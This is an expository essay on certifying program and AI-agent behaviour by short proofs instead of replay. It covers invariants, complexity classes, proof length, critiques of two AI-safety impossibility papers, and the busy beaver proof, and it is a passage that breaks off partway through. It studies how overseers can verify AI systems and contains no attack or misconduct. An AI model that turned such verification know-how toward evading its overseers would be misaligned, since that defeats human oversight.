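# When Short Arguments About AI Behaviour Can Replace Exhaustive Simulation

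## What does it mean to certify a computation without replaying it?

To certify a computation is to establish some fact about what it does in a form that another party can check. That party, the overseer, is a person or program that must decide whether the computation has a given property, for instance that an AI agent never deleted a file outside its own folder. The overseer can always replay the computation, either by running it again or by going through a complete record of its steps, but the work this takes grows with the length of the run. Sometimes a short argument about the program can settle the matter without anyone following the steps. Programmers have used such arguments since the late 1960s, mostly on code that people wrote and understood.

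Long runs by AI systems make it more attractive to certify a result with a short argument instead of replay, but also harder. Replaying a run takes about as much computation as the original, and the overseer may be less capable than the system being checked. Whether a short argument can replace replay depends on whether one exists and whether the overseer has reason to trust its axioms.

### Traces, theories and proofs

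*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) introduced the standard model of computation, a machine with a finite table of rules and a tape of squares, each with room for one symbol. The machine's next step depends only on the symbols on the tape, the square it is scanning and which of its finitely many internal states it is in. Turing called these together the complete configuration, and the change from one complete configuration to the next a move. A computation is a sequence of moves that follows the table, and its trace is the list of complete configurations in order. Laptops and neural networks also fit this description, with memory in place of the tape.

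A theory is a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference. The list of axioms may be infinite, as long as a machine can determine whether a given formula is on it. Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers, has a few axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every property its language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A proof is a sequence of formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule.

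Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, also requires that a machine be able to recognise an axiom in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the formula's length. The machine can then recognise a proof in polynomial time too. Pudlák measures a proof's length by the number of symbols it contains, which is the natural measure for an overseer who has to read it.

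Whether a proof can be trusted depends on the theory it comes from. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes, so a proof in it carries no information. Soundness is stronger, requiring that every statement of the relevant kind that the theory proves is true. A consistent theory can prove that a program eventually stops when the program actually runs for ever, because no finite stretch of the trace will contradict the claim. An overseer who relied on that proof would wait indefinitely for the program to stop.

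### Replay is already a proof

A trace can be converted quite directly into a proof. Turing, who needed this fact as a lemma, translated the machine's table of rules into a logical formula and showed that, for every n, one can prove from it a statement meaning "the n-th complete configuration is so and so". The statement about the starting configuration is trivial to prove. The statement about configuration n + 1 follows from the statement about configuration n and the rule the machine applied, which is part of the formula. Chaining t of these steps together gives a proof of the machine's exact configuration after t moves.

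A proof that replays a t-step run has t links, each about as long as the description of a configuration. A machine can reach at most t new squares in t moves, so even if the proof copies out the whole tape at every link, it takes roughly t^2 symbols for a long run on a short input. A proof that records only the changes can be shorter. Replay therefore sets an upper limit on the proof length needed. Even a weak theory can prove what a t-step run does with a proof not much longer than the trace. Pudlák relies on the same fact for proof checking. If a string is a proof in some theory T, then a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that it is one, with a proof whose length is polynomial in the lengths of the string and the sentence it proves.

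The proofs of interest are far below this limit. They can be that short because a statement about an enormous run can itself be short. Arithmetic textbooks often write the number n as a zero followed by n strokes, so 10^100 would take 10^100 strokes. Pudlák instead uses binary numerals, whose length is about log n, so 10^100 takes 333 digits. Although a trace of 10^100 steps would not fit in the universe, the statement "This program does not do X in its first 10^100 steps" fits on a page.

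### Three claims an overseer may want settled

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a gatekeeper who reads the code of every small program an AI assistant submits and uses it to decide whether the program may run. The forbidden operation is "opening the safe". The gatekeeper might want to know any of the following.

- Output claim: this run gave output y.
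- Run claim: this run of t steps never does X.
- All-inputs claim: no input of length n leads the agent to do X.

Checking an output claim by replay takes about t steps. Checking a run claim takes about the same, since the overseer goes through the same trace and looks for X at every line. The claims still differ, because an output claim leaves open how the output was produced, so the overseer can verify it through a different derivation. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) gives a small example. It starts from a definition of a^b whose evaluation, and with it the derivation of the answer, grows in proportion to b. A faster definition computes the power for half the exponent and squares it, so the derivation grows only with the logarithm of b. With b at one million, about twenty halvings replace a million multiplications. An overseer who wants the output of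 the slow program can use the fast derivation, given a lemma that the two definitions always agree. This lemma has to be proved only once, by induction. But the fast derivation doesn't help with a run claim about the slow program, such as whether it ever overflowed its memory.

Run claims often have no time limit, such as the claim that a program will never do X. On a machine of fixed size, this reduces to a claim with a time limit, though the limit can be impractically large. As Pérez-Acle points out, a machine with m bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next move, has at most 2^m configurations. If it has not done X within 2^m steps, it has returned to an earlier configuration and will repeat the same steps forever without doing X. For a machine with one kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, the limit is 2^8192 steps, which is more than 10^2466.

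Before releasing a system, a developer usually needs the all-inputs claim. There are 2^n inputs of n bits, so checking this claim by replay takes up to t × 2^n steps. An extra step in the run adds only one line to each trace, but an extra bit of input doubles the number of traces. A forty-character prompt at eight bits per character has 320 bits, so there are about 2 × 10^96 possible prompts, too many for any overseer to replay however short each run is.

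An argument that treats the input as a variable avoids the doubling. *The Formalization of two Computational Models in Dafny* (2026) gives such an argument for a small Turing machine that reads a string of 1s and accepts it if the length is even. A single proof, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, shows that the machine halts on every input, whatever its length. The proof derives the number of steps from the input's length and links the starting configuration to the halting one through an intermediate configuration.

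### A counter, and a rule that nobody understands

Take a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step, for 10^100 steps. Does it ever output an odd number? A machine that replayed 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need 10^82 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The argument takes three lines:

1. 0 is even.
2. If x is even, then x + 2 is even.
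3. By induction, the counter is even after every step, so it never outputs an odd number.

Evenness is an invariant, a property that holds at the start of the run and that every step preserves. The number 10^100 does not occur in the argument. A fully formal proof would be longer than three lines because it must define "even" and derive line 2 from the axioms for addition, but that work is the same for ten steps as for 10^100. A slightly stronger invariant, that the counter shows 2k after k steps, also proves the output claim that the final value is 2 × 10^100.

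The invariant can differ from the property the overseer cares about. Suppose the overseer worries that the counter might show 7. It never does, but "the counter does not show 7" is not an invariant, because a counter at 5 satisfies it and then moves to 7 on the next step. The proof has to use a stronger property, that the counter is always even. This is easy to spot for a counter, but for a real program, finding the right stronger property usually takes most of the effort.

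A different rule halves a number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3, adds 1 and halves the result if it is odd. From 7 the sequence runs 11, 17, 26, 13, 20, 10, 5, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 under this rule. It was still unproved in November 2026, when *Coalescence of orbits, natural density of invariant sets and primes* (Petojević and Tamura, 2026) surveyed the partial results. Terence Tao proved that almost every starting number, in a precise sense of "almost every", eventually falls below any bound that grows without limit, however slowly. ProofAtlas, a site for machine-checked mathematics, lists a September 2026 result that some fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. Neither result settles the conjecture, because it is a claim about all inputs and a single exception would make it false.

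Consider a program that applies the Collatz rule to its input until it reaches 1 and then stops. Nobody knows an invariant that excludes a second loop or an endless climb, so an overseer who wants to be sure that the program always stops has to fall back on replay. Replay is feasible for a single very large input. *Numerical verification of the Collatz conjecture for billion digit random numbers* (Elsenhans, 2025) presents an algorithm that follows a number of up to ten billion decimal digits on a standard PC. Checking every input is much harder. *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture* (Angeltveit, 2026) gives the record as every number below 2^71 and describes a method that should extend this by six bits, to 2^77, with similar computing resources.

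Even these searches use some argument to avoid replaying every run in full. Elsenhans explains that a search working upwards from 1 can abandon a run as soon as it drops below its starting number, because the search has already dealt with the smaller number. Every even number drops on the first step. A number of the form 4k + 1 becomes 6k + 2 and then 3k + 1, which is smaller than 4k + 1 for any k above 0. That leaves only numbers of the form 4k + 3, a quarter of the inputs, to run. Partial arguments like these can save a great deal of computing, but they don't prove a claim about all n.

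Pérez-Acle ran step-limited tests on a related pair of programs. One looks for an even number that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one, so it is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, another open problem, is true. The other is a Collatz analogue. Both passed at every limit from ten steps to a million. A control program, which opens the safe if it finds a square of at least one million, also passed the shorter tests but failed the longer ones at step 1,001. Passing a million-step test proves the run claim for those million steps, which would have been useful for a program like the control, but it doesn't prove that the program stays safe after that.

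### Existence, finding and checking

Saying that a short proof exists leaves out most of the work an overseer has to do. Even existence is uncertain in general, because complexity theorists don't know whether every long run has a short certificate, meaning any short piece of data that lets a checker confirm a claim quickly. Whether a particular statement has a short proof can also depend on the theory used to prove it, since a stronger theory may allow a much shorter proof.

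Finding the proof takes computation beyond that needed to check it. Pérez-Acle describes a certificate as "quick to check, possibly endless to find". Blind search through binary strings of length L has up to 2^L candidates to try. At 300 bits, which is too short for almost any proof, that is already about 2 × 10^90. If the claim has no step limit, there may be no proof to find, and running the search will not reveal this.

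A short certificate can still take too long to check. Suppose someone claims that a program opens the safe at step 10^100. The natural certificate is the step number, which has only 333 binary digits, but the natural way to check it is to run the program for 10^100 steps, which makes the certificate useless. A proof in Pudlák's sense avoids this problem because the time to check it is polynomial in the proof's length, however long the computation it describes.

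A recent AI result gives some idea of how much longer it can take to find a proof than to check it. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's account, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words). Translating the proof into Lean, a language with a mechanical proof checker, and verifying it took another 17 hours, so the check alone took less than that.

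An overseer who trusts Lean and has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem can accept the theorem without reading any of the 2.7 million messages. The theorem is about fluids, so it doesn't establish whether any agent misbehaved during those 88 hours. That is a run claim, which would need a proof about the agents.

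## Does every long computation have a short proof of what it does?

Nobody knows whether every long deterministic computation, in which each configuration fixes the next, has a short proof of what it does. The question is equivalent to an open problem in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Claims about every input lead to a second open problem. For programs that can make free choices along the way, the answer is no. Whichever sound theory the overseer chooses, some true claims about those programs have no short proof in it.

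### One run of 2^n steps

The claim "program M, started on input x, outputs 1 within 2^n steps", where M and x together take up n bits, can be written in about 2n bits, but checking it by replay takes up to 2^n steps. A proof counts as short if its length is at most some fixed power of n. With n = 300 and a proof of n^3 symbols, the overseer can use a laptop to check 27 million symbols instead of replaying up to 2 × 10^90 steps. Claims about a run can be put in the same form. For example, the claim that M never does X in its first 2^n steps becomes a claim about M's output if M is changed to watch for X and output 1 if it reaches the limit without doing X.

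*A Verifier Hierarchy* (Kaptein, 2025) defines the two relevant classes of problems. EXP contains the yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in 2^(n^k) steps for some fixed k. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes answers all have a certificate of polynomial length that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. Every NP problem is also in EXP, because a program can try every possible certificate.

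Suppose that some sound theory had a short proof of every true claim of the form above. Then EXP and NP would be the same class:

1. Take any problem in EXP and a program M that solves it. A yes answer on input x is the claim that M outputs 1 on x within 2^(n^k) steps.
2. Pad x with blank symbols until the input is about n^k long. The claim now has the required form, and its length is still polynomial in n.
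3. By assumption, the claim has a proof of polynomial length if it is true. If it is false it has no proof, because the theory is sound.
4. The proof therefore serves as a certificate, and the problem is in NP.

The converse also holds. If EXP = NP, some checker V accepts a short certificate for every true claim of this form and for no false one. We can then extend Peano arithmetic with the axiom that every claim V accepts is true. The extended theory is still sound, and it proves each true claim by replaying V's short run and applying the axiom. An overseer would still need a reason to believe the axiom.

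The question still appears to be open after the AI results of 2026. P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, is known to differ from EXP, so a proof that EXP = NP would also show that P ≠ NP. P versus NP had no published solution in late November 2026. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, described a public attempt in which AI agents produced 457 lemmas in about twenty hours, all of which passed the proof checker Lean, and judged that it had brought the answer no closer. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported rumours of unpublished results, which are weak evidence.

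EXP ≠ NP could be proved without settling P versus NP, so researchers have to look for a proof separately. The nearest published result seems to be VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved it. VP ≠ VNP concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. Anthropic's bound is at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations for an n × n matrix, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. Researchers have seen VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the 1970s, but no known argument leads from it to EXP ≠ NP.

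### Fast answers and short proofs

The time hierarchy theorem shows that P and EXP differ. Its proof constructs a program D that takes the code of a program q, runs q on that code for up to 2^n steps, and outputs the opposite of q's answer. Suppose some q finished well within 2^n steps and gave the same answer as D on every input. Given q's code, D would run q to the end and output the opposite answer, which is a contradiction. No much faster program can therefore reproduce D's answers, so long runs have no general shortcut. This does not by itself rule out short proofs of what those runs do.

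The same trick fails against a checker. D can differ from a program by running it once and flipping the answer. To differ from a checker with certificates of b bits, D has to output 1 exactly when no certificate works, and the obvious way to find out is to try all 2^b of them. If b is n^3, that takes far more than D's 2^n steps. With 2^(n^4) steps, D could try every certificate for this checker, but not for a checker whose certificates have n^5 bits.

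Kaptein uses the theorem to derive a minimum certificate length. If deciding a problem takes f steps, and a checker with b-bit certificates takes g steps, then b must be at least about log2(f/g), since otherwise a solver could try every certificate and finish in fewer than f steps. Each extra bit can at most halve the checker's work. For a problem that takes 2^300 steps and a checker allowed a trillion steps (about 2^40), the minimum is about 260 bits. Replay has about 10^90 lines, and as far as anyone can prove, the shortest certificate could be any length between the two. The bound doesn't support Kaptein's further claim that any EXP problem with a polynomial-time verifier needs certificates of more than polynomial length. Dividing 2^(n^k) by a polynomial and taking the logarithm gives about n^k bits, which is polynomial.

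"Computational irreducibility" also concerns computing the answer. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who coined the term in the 1980s, argues that for many simple systems, running them is the fastest way to predict what they will do. A standard example is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Wolfram relied mostly on computer experiments, but Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later gave a formal definition. Roughly, a function is irreducible if every program that computes its n-th value must first compute the earlier values, or something that easily yields them. They showed that no program can compute the n-th value of such a function faster than step-by-step simulation does.

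An irreducible process can still have short proofs about it. Suppose a program runs Rule 30 for 2^n steps, reads the last row as a binary number and doubles it. Perhaps nobody can find the result without running all the steps, but a two-line proof shows that it is even. The exact result might also have a short certificate. Irreducibility would only imply that nobody could find the certificate quickly, since finding it and reading off the result would be a shortcut. So even if an AI system is irreducible, whether an overseer must simulate it depends on which property the overseer cares about.

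### Runs with free choices

A nondeterministic machine's rules allow more than one move at some steps. An AI agent is in a similar position if its next action depends on a user's reply or a random draw. The natural question about such a machine is whether some sequence of choices leads it to do X within 2^n steps. NEXP is the class of such problems, with a step limit of 2^(n^k) for some fixed k. The list of choices is a certificate for a yes answer, but it can be exponentially long.

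A cleverer proof can't always replace the long list, because the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem shows that NEXP and NP differ. The theorem's contrarian program, D, runs into the difficulty described above: to flip the answer of an opponent that makes choices, it has to try all of those choices. The standard proof gets round this by delaying the flip. For each opponent q, it sets aside a stretch of input lengths from a to b, with b very much larger than a. On an input of length i below b, D copies q's answer for length i + 1, which it can do by making q's choices itself. On length b, D has enough time to try every sequence of choices q could make on length a, and it outputs the opposite of q's answer there.

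Now suppose q agreed with D throughout. Then D's answer at a would equal q's at a + 1, which would equal D's at a + 1, and so on up to D's answer at b. But D's answer at b is the opposite of q's at a, which by assumption equals D's at a. D's answers at a and b would therefore be both equal and opposite, which is a contradiction.

If a sound theory had a short proof of every true claim that some sequence of choices leads to X, those proofs would serve as certificates and NEXP would equal NP, which the theorem rules out. So for every sound theory and every polynomial, some true claims have no proof within that polynomial bound. The theorem's full strength also implies that, for infinitely many n, some true claim about a 2^n-step run needs a proof of at least 2^(cn) symbols, where c is a positive constant that depends on how quickly a machine can check the theory's proofs. Replaying the machine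 along the right choices gives a proof about as long as the square of the number of steps, so in these cases a cleverer proof can improve on replay by at most a fixed power.

A safety case usually needs the negative claim that no sequence of choices leads to X. True claims of this kind do not all have short proofs either. If they did, recognising them would be in NP and hence in EXP. A deterministic program can swap its yes and no answers without running longer, so recognising true positive claims would be in EXP too. NEXP would then equal EXP, and one could restate every positive claim as a negative one and give it a short proof, which the theorem excludes.

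The theorem limits each theory separately. Any true claim has a one-line proof in a theory that takes it as an axiom, though an overseer would have little reason to trust that axiom. The limit also applies only to written proofs, and a checker that can toss coins and question the prover can verify more. The theorem guarantees that hard claims exist, but it doesn't show whether an overseer would ever meet one.

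### Every input at once

Even when a claim covers all inputs, each run may be short. In that case, any input that makes the program behave unsafely is a short certificate that the program is unsafe, because anyone can check it by running the program on that input. The question "is this program safe on every n-bit input?" is therefore in coNP, the class of problems whose no answers have short certificates, but the overseer wants a short certificate for the yes answer.

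Propositional logic is the usual setting for this question. Give each bit of the trace its own true-or-false variable, and write a formula meaning "if these variables describe a run of the program, the run does not do X". The program is safe on every input exactly if the formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true however one sets the variables. In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a propositional proof system as any polynomial-time checker that accepts at least one proof of every tautology and no proof of anything else. Kolář (2026), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes*, restates their theorem: a proof system with polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies exists if and only if NP = coNP. (Kolář's own thesis, that the definition of NP cannot be satisfied, is mistaken. The paper itself grants that every language it constructs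 satisfies the definition.)

Some proof system has short proofs of all tautologies if and only if NP = coNP (the Cook–Reckhow theorem). If such a system exists, its proofs are short certificates for tautologies. Recognising tautologies is as hard as any problem in coNP, so all of coNP would then lie in NP. The two classes would be equal, because each consists of the complements of the problems in the other. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then tautologies have short certificates, and the program that checks them is a proof system with short proofs.

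Most researchers expect the two classes to differ. Proving that they do would also prove P ≠ NP, because P is unchanged when yes and no answers are swapped. The proof is therefore at least as hard as the problem Maier's agents were working on. Logicians have shown that particular proof systems lack short proofs for some tautologies, but each result leaves open whether other systems have them. Kolář quotes a warning from the logician Jan Krajíček that working through ever stronger systems this way would never end, unless some system turns out to be optimal, meaning that proofs from every other system can be efficiently translated into it.

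If P = NP, an overseer could decide all-inputs claims about short runs in polynomial time, without needing a proof. But NP would then differ from EXP, so some long deterministic runs would have no short proof. If EXP = NP, all-inputs claims about short runs and claims about long deterministic runs would both have short proofs, because swapping yes and no leaves EXP unchanged and NP would therefore equal coNP. That is the best case for an overseer who can only read proofs, but few complexity theorists expect it to be true.

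### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Until October 2026, many statements about the minimum time needed to solve such problems rested on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a list, each with at most three variables. An all-inputs claim translates directly into 3-SAT. The clauses describe a run that does X, and the program never does X if no setting satisfies them all.

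The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that for some constant c above zero no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps. In August 2026, the open-problem listing *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* gave the record as about 1.307^n steps. On 26 October OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic refuted it independently. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^O(n log log n/√log n). The exponent grows a little more slowly than n, so the algorithm beats 2^(cn) for every c above zero once n is large. The running time is still far from polynomial, so P versus NP stays open, as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) pointed out the next day.

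Some hardness results that depended on ETH no longer hold. In the Cluster Editing problem, one has to turn a network into separate, fully connected groups by adding or deleting at most k links. Cao and Chen conjectured that it can be solved in time subexponential in k, and others refuted the conjecture assuming ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now gives such an algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set among the problems that also gain subexponential algorithms. Variants that require a connected solution may not gain, because the natural encoding of connectedness uses about n log n variables, which cancels the small saving in the exponent.

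Most of the other bounds survive in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It rules out an exponent such as n^0.99 but allows n/log n. For 3-SAT formulas that can be drawn in the plane without crossings, ETH had excluded any exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still excludes n^0.49. It cannot recover a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* recovers some of these factors from a different assumption, that no algorithm finds k mutually linked points among n in a time that, for every fixed k, grows no faster than the same fixed power of n. Molter proves seven new bounds, and six match the function in the old exponent, with a technical condition on how the saving sets in.

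Because a trace is already a proof, an overseer can prove that a 3-SAT formula with n variables has no solution by combining a run of the new algorithm that finds no satisfying assignment with one general proof that the algorithm is correct. Such proofs can therefore be shorter than 2^(cn) for every c above zero, and any conjecture that they must be longer is also false. This is of limited help with real programs, because the formula has a variable for every bit of the trace, while plain replay only has to go through the settings of the input bits. The new algorithm does better than replay only if the program does very little work per input bit. Size is also an obstacle. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same type beats the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, which is far more than any real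 program would produce.

The hierarchy theorems and the Cook–Reckhow theorem don't depend on ETH, so the earlier arguments still hold. But further progress on 3-SAT could answer the question about deterministic runs. Brunner and colleagues measure progress by the power index, the smallest α for which an algorithm takes roughly 2^(L^α) steps on inputs of length L. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the index is 1, and the new algorithms don't lower it. If it fell to 0, every NP problem would have an algorithm that takes fewer than 2^√n steps on large inputs. The time hierarchy theorem would then imply EXP ≠ NP, and some long deterministic runs would provably have no short proof.

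### Two impossibility arguments about AI safety

Two papers from 2026 conclude from older theorems that no verifier can verify AI safety in general. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes a single interaction as a string x that contains the input, the system's output and the policy it should obey. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a million random bits have much higher complexity than a million zeros. Hasan assumes a sound theory whose proofs a program can list, and a "richness" condition under which, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of all strings of that length comply with the policy. Some compliant strings therefore have very high complexity.

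Hasan then proves that, for every large enough n, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies, and the complexity of x exceeds n". If it could, a short program could search through the proofs, find the first statement of this form and print its x. The program would need only about log n bits beyond a fixed amount, so x would have low complexity. The proof is correct and closely follows one that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant strings of high complexity. This is a different statement, because the difficulty is in proving that the complexity of x exceeds n, and the overseer only asked whether x complies.

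Suppose the policy is that a car must not exceed 30 kilometres an hour, and x contains the chosen speed along with a million bits of camera noise. Proving compliance takes one comparison, however random the noise is. More generally, if a program can check the policy, the trace of that check is a proof, so the conclusion is false for every such policy. Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof. That may well be good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion, because a fixed checker would have to accept those proofs, and some of them would not exist if the conclusion were right.

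*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies mainly on two classical theorems. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no program can even list the sentences of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. The paper uses finite structures to model hardware. It assumes that an AGI could be any program, that it may rewrite itself by any computable rule, and that a verifier must be fast and right about every case.

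Under those assumptions the static limits hold, but Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can settle any one fixed finite structure, and that the intractability result for fixed structures concerns only worst-case specifications. The paper's example is chess, which is finite but has about 10^44 positions. Such limits are hard to apply to a particular system, because its developer doesn't need a verifier that is right about every program. A checker that accepts programs with a valid proof and rejects the rest can be both sound and fast. It will reject some safe programs, as Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper would have to, but the developer can then write a different program.

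The argument about self-modification has a more specific flaw. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will keep its safety status, and infers that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. In one counterexample, a program is safe if it answers every input and never outputs 7, and each new version outputs the old version's answer plus 2. This modification rule meets the theorem's conditions, since it turns the safe program that always outputs 5 into an unsafe one, while a program that never answers stays unsafe. But if the first program always outputs 0, its successors output 2, 4, 6 and so on. The system's behaviour never stops changing, yet the induction that worked for the counter proves every version safe.

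A system built to be checkable would work on the same principle, with an invariant that every permitted modification must preserve. Gumbau Mezquita considers such restrictions, including proof-carrying code (programs that ship with a proof for the recipient to check), a sacrifice of generality. That is fair, because such a system will refuse some harmless changes. How much generality it loses depends on how many useful programs and modifications have proofs that someone can find, which a worst-case theorem does not estimate.

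## How often do short arguments work on programs too long to run?

The busy beaver problem gives some evidence of how many programs have proofs that people can find, because solving it means proving something about every program of a given size. The mathematician Tibor Radó posed it in 1962. It concerns all Turing machines with n internal states and two tape symbols, 0 and 1, that start on a tape of zeros. Some of these machines halt and the rest run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps any halting machine takes. Proving its value requires showing, for each machine, either when it halts or that it never does. Halting can stand in for any event an overseer worries about, just as an output of 1 did earlier.

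No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, anyone could tell whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps. Mathematicians have still proved individual values, and by 1983 they had the first four: 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) = 47,176,870. Members of the online collaboration bbchallenge wrote the proof and checked it in Coq, a proof checker now called Rocq.

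### The five-state machines

The rules of a five-state machine fill a table with ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry can take 21 values, including a blank that makes the machine halt, so there are 21^10 tables, or about 16.7 trillion. The collaboration started from an empty table, ran the machine until it reached a missing entry, tried every way of filling that entry, and repeated this for each result. If a machine runs forever on a partly filled table, it never uses the missing entries, so one argument covers every way of filling them. For example, a machine whose first rule is to leave the 0, move right and stay in the same state will move right forever. This settles 21^9 tables, about 794 billion. The collaboration also skipped mirror images and machines that differ only in the names of their states, which left 181,385,789 machines.

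Of these, 48,379,894 halt, and running them is enough to confirm it. The other 133,005,895 never halt, so each needs an argument. Blanchard and colleagues give roughly this breakdown:

| Method | Machines settled | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | 175,373,810 | The machine halts early or starts repeating itself |
| n-gram sets | 6,005,142 | No pattern of symbols that can arise around the head leads to halting |
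| Repeated words | 6,577 | The same, treating a block that repeats a few times as one that may repeat any number of times |
| Full runs | 183 | The machine halts within 47,176,870 steps |
| Reduction | 24 | After a few steps, the machine behaves like one already settled |
| Finite automata | 23 | A supplied automaton separates the start from every configuration that leads to halting |
| Weighted automata | 17 | Supplied automata that also keep a count describe an invariant |
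| Individual proofs | 13 | A separate proof for each machine |

Loop detection settled 96.7% of the machines, nearly all of them with a limit of 130 steps, and n-gram sets settled another 3.3%. About one machine in 26,500 needed another method.

The 13 individual proofs were much harder. One machine, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after about 5.42 × 10^51 steps, and each round of the loop takes 8,468,569,863 steps. Another, Skelet #17, was the last to be solved, and its Coq proof is almost 7,000 lines long. The machine's whole rule table fits in 34 characters, so even a very short program can need a long proof.

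The Coq proof is far shorter than 181 million separate arguments would be, because it proves once that each automatic method is correct, then runs the method inside Coq. This takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores, or a fifth of a millisecond of processor time per machine. A reader who trusts Coq only has to read the 121-line file that states the theorem and defines its terms. Marcelo Fornet has since used Anthropic's model Claude to translate the proof into Lean, according to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026).

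### What a certificate contains

For a machine that returns to an earlier configuration, the certificate consists of two numbers, the step where the loop starts and the loop's length. The checker runs the machine to the end of the loop and compares the configurations at its start and end. More often, the machine repeats the same actions while moving along the tape. This also counts as a loop if the head is at the same edge of the visited tape at the start of two consecutive rounds, since the tape beyond that edge contains only zeros.

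A machine can also run forever without looping, and then the proof needs an invariant, as it did for the counter. Take a machine with three states and these rules:

- In state A, it moves right over 1s. At a 0 it writes 1, moves left and switches to B.
- In state B, it moves left over 1s. At a 0 it writes 1, moves right and switches to C.
- In state C, if it reads a 1, it moves right and switches to A. If it reads a 0, it halts.

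The machine builds a block of 1s and sweeps back and forth across it, adding a 1 at each end. Every sweep is longer than the last, so no loop detector will catch it.

To write down a configuration, put the state's letter just before the symbol the head is reading, and leave out the endless zeros on both sides. Let `1*` mean any number of 1s, possibly none, and `1+` at least one. The certificate consists of four patterns: `1*A1*`, `1*B1+`, `B01+` and `1C1+`. The starting configuration, plain `A`, fits `1*A1*`. The machine can only halt if C reads a 0, and in `1C1+` it always reads a 1. It remains to check that no step leads outside the patterns:

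- From `1*A1*`, the machine stays in the pattern while A reads 1s. When A reads a 0, the result fits `1*B1+`, or `B01+` if there were no 1s to the left.
- From `1*B1+`, the machine stays in the pattern until B passes the left end of the block, which gives `B01+`.
- From `B01+`, the next configuration fits `1C1+`.
- From `1C1+`, the next configuration fits `1*A1*`.

The machine therefore never halts. The patterns include configurations that the machine never reaches, such as `1A1` with nothing else on the tape, but the argument still holds because none of them leads to halting.

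Patterns like these form a regular language, so a finite automaton, a program with a fixed number of states and no other memory, can recognise them by reading the string once from left to right. For 23 five-state machines, the certificate in the Coq proof is such an automaton. It accepts every configuration from which the machine would eventually halt, and the checker confirms that it rejects the starting configuration, so the machine never halts. The check is quick, but finding some of these automata took several weeks of essentially brute-force search.

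The n-gram method builds the invariant itself, so it needs no supplied certificate. It records the state, the symbol under the head and the n symbols on each side. When the head moves, a new symbol comes into view that the record doesn't include, so the method tries every continuation consistent with the strings already recorded on that side. If it stops finding anything new without reaching a halting rule, the machine runs forever.

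### Accelerated simulation

An inductive argument can also replace part of a run. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) gives exact rules for a six-state machine called Antihydra. At certain moments the machine is in a configuration (*a*, *b*), where the tape holds a block of *a* 1s, a single 0 and a block of *b* 1s, with the head just to the right.

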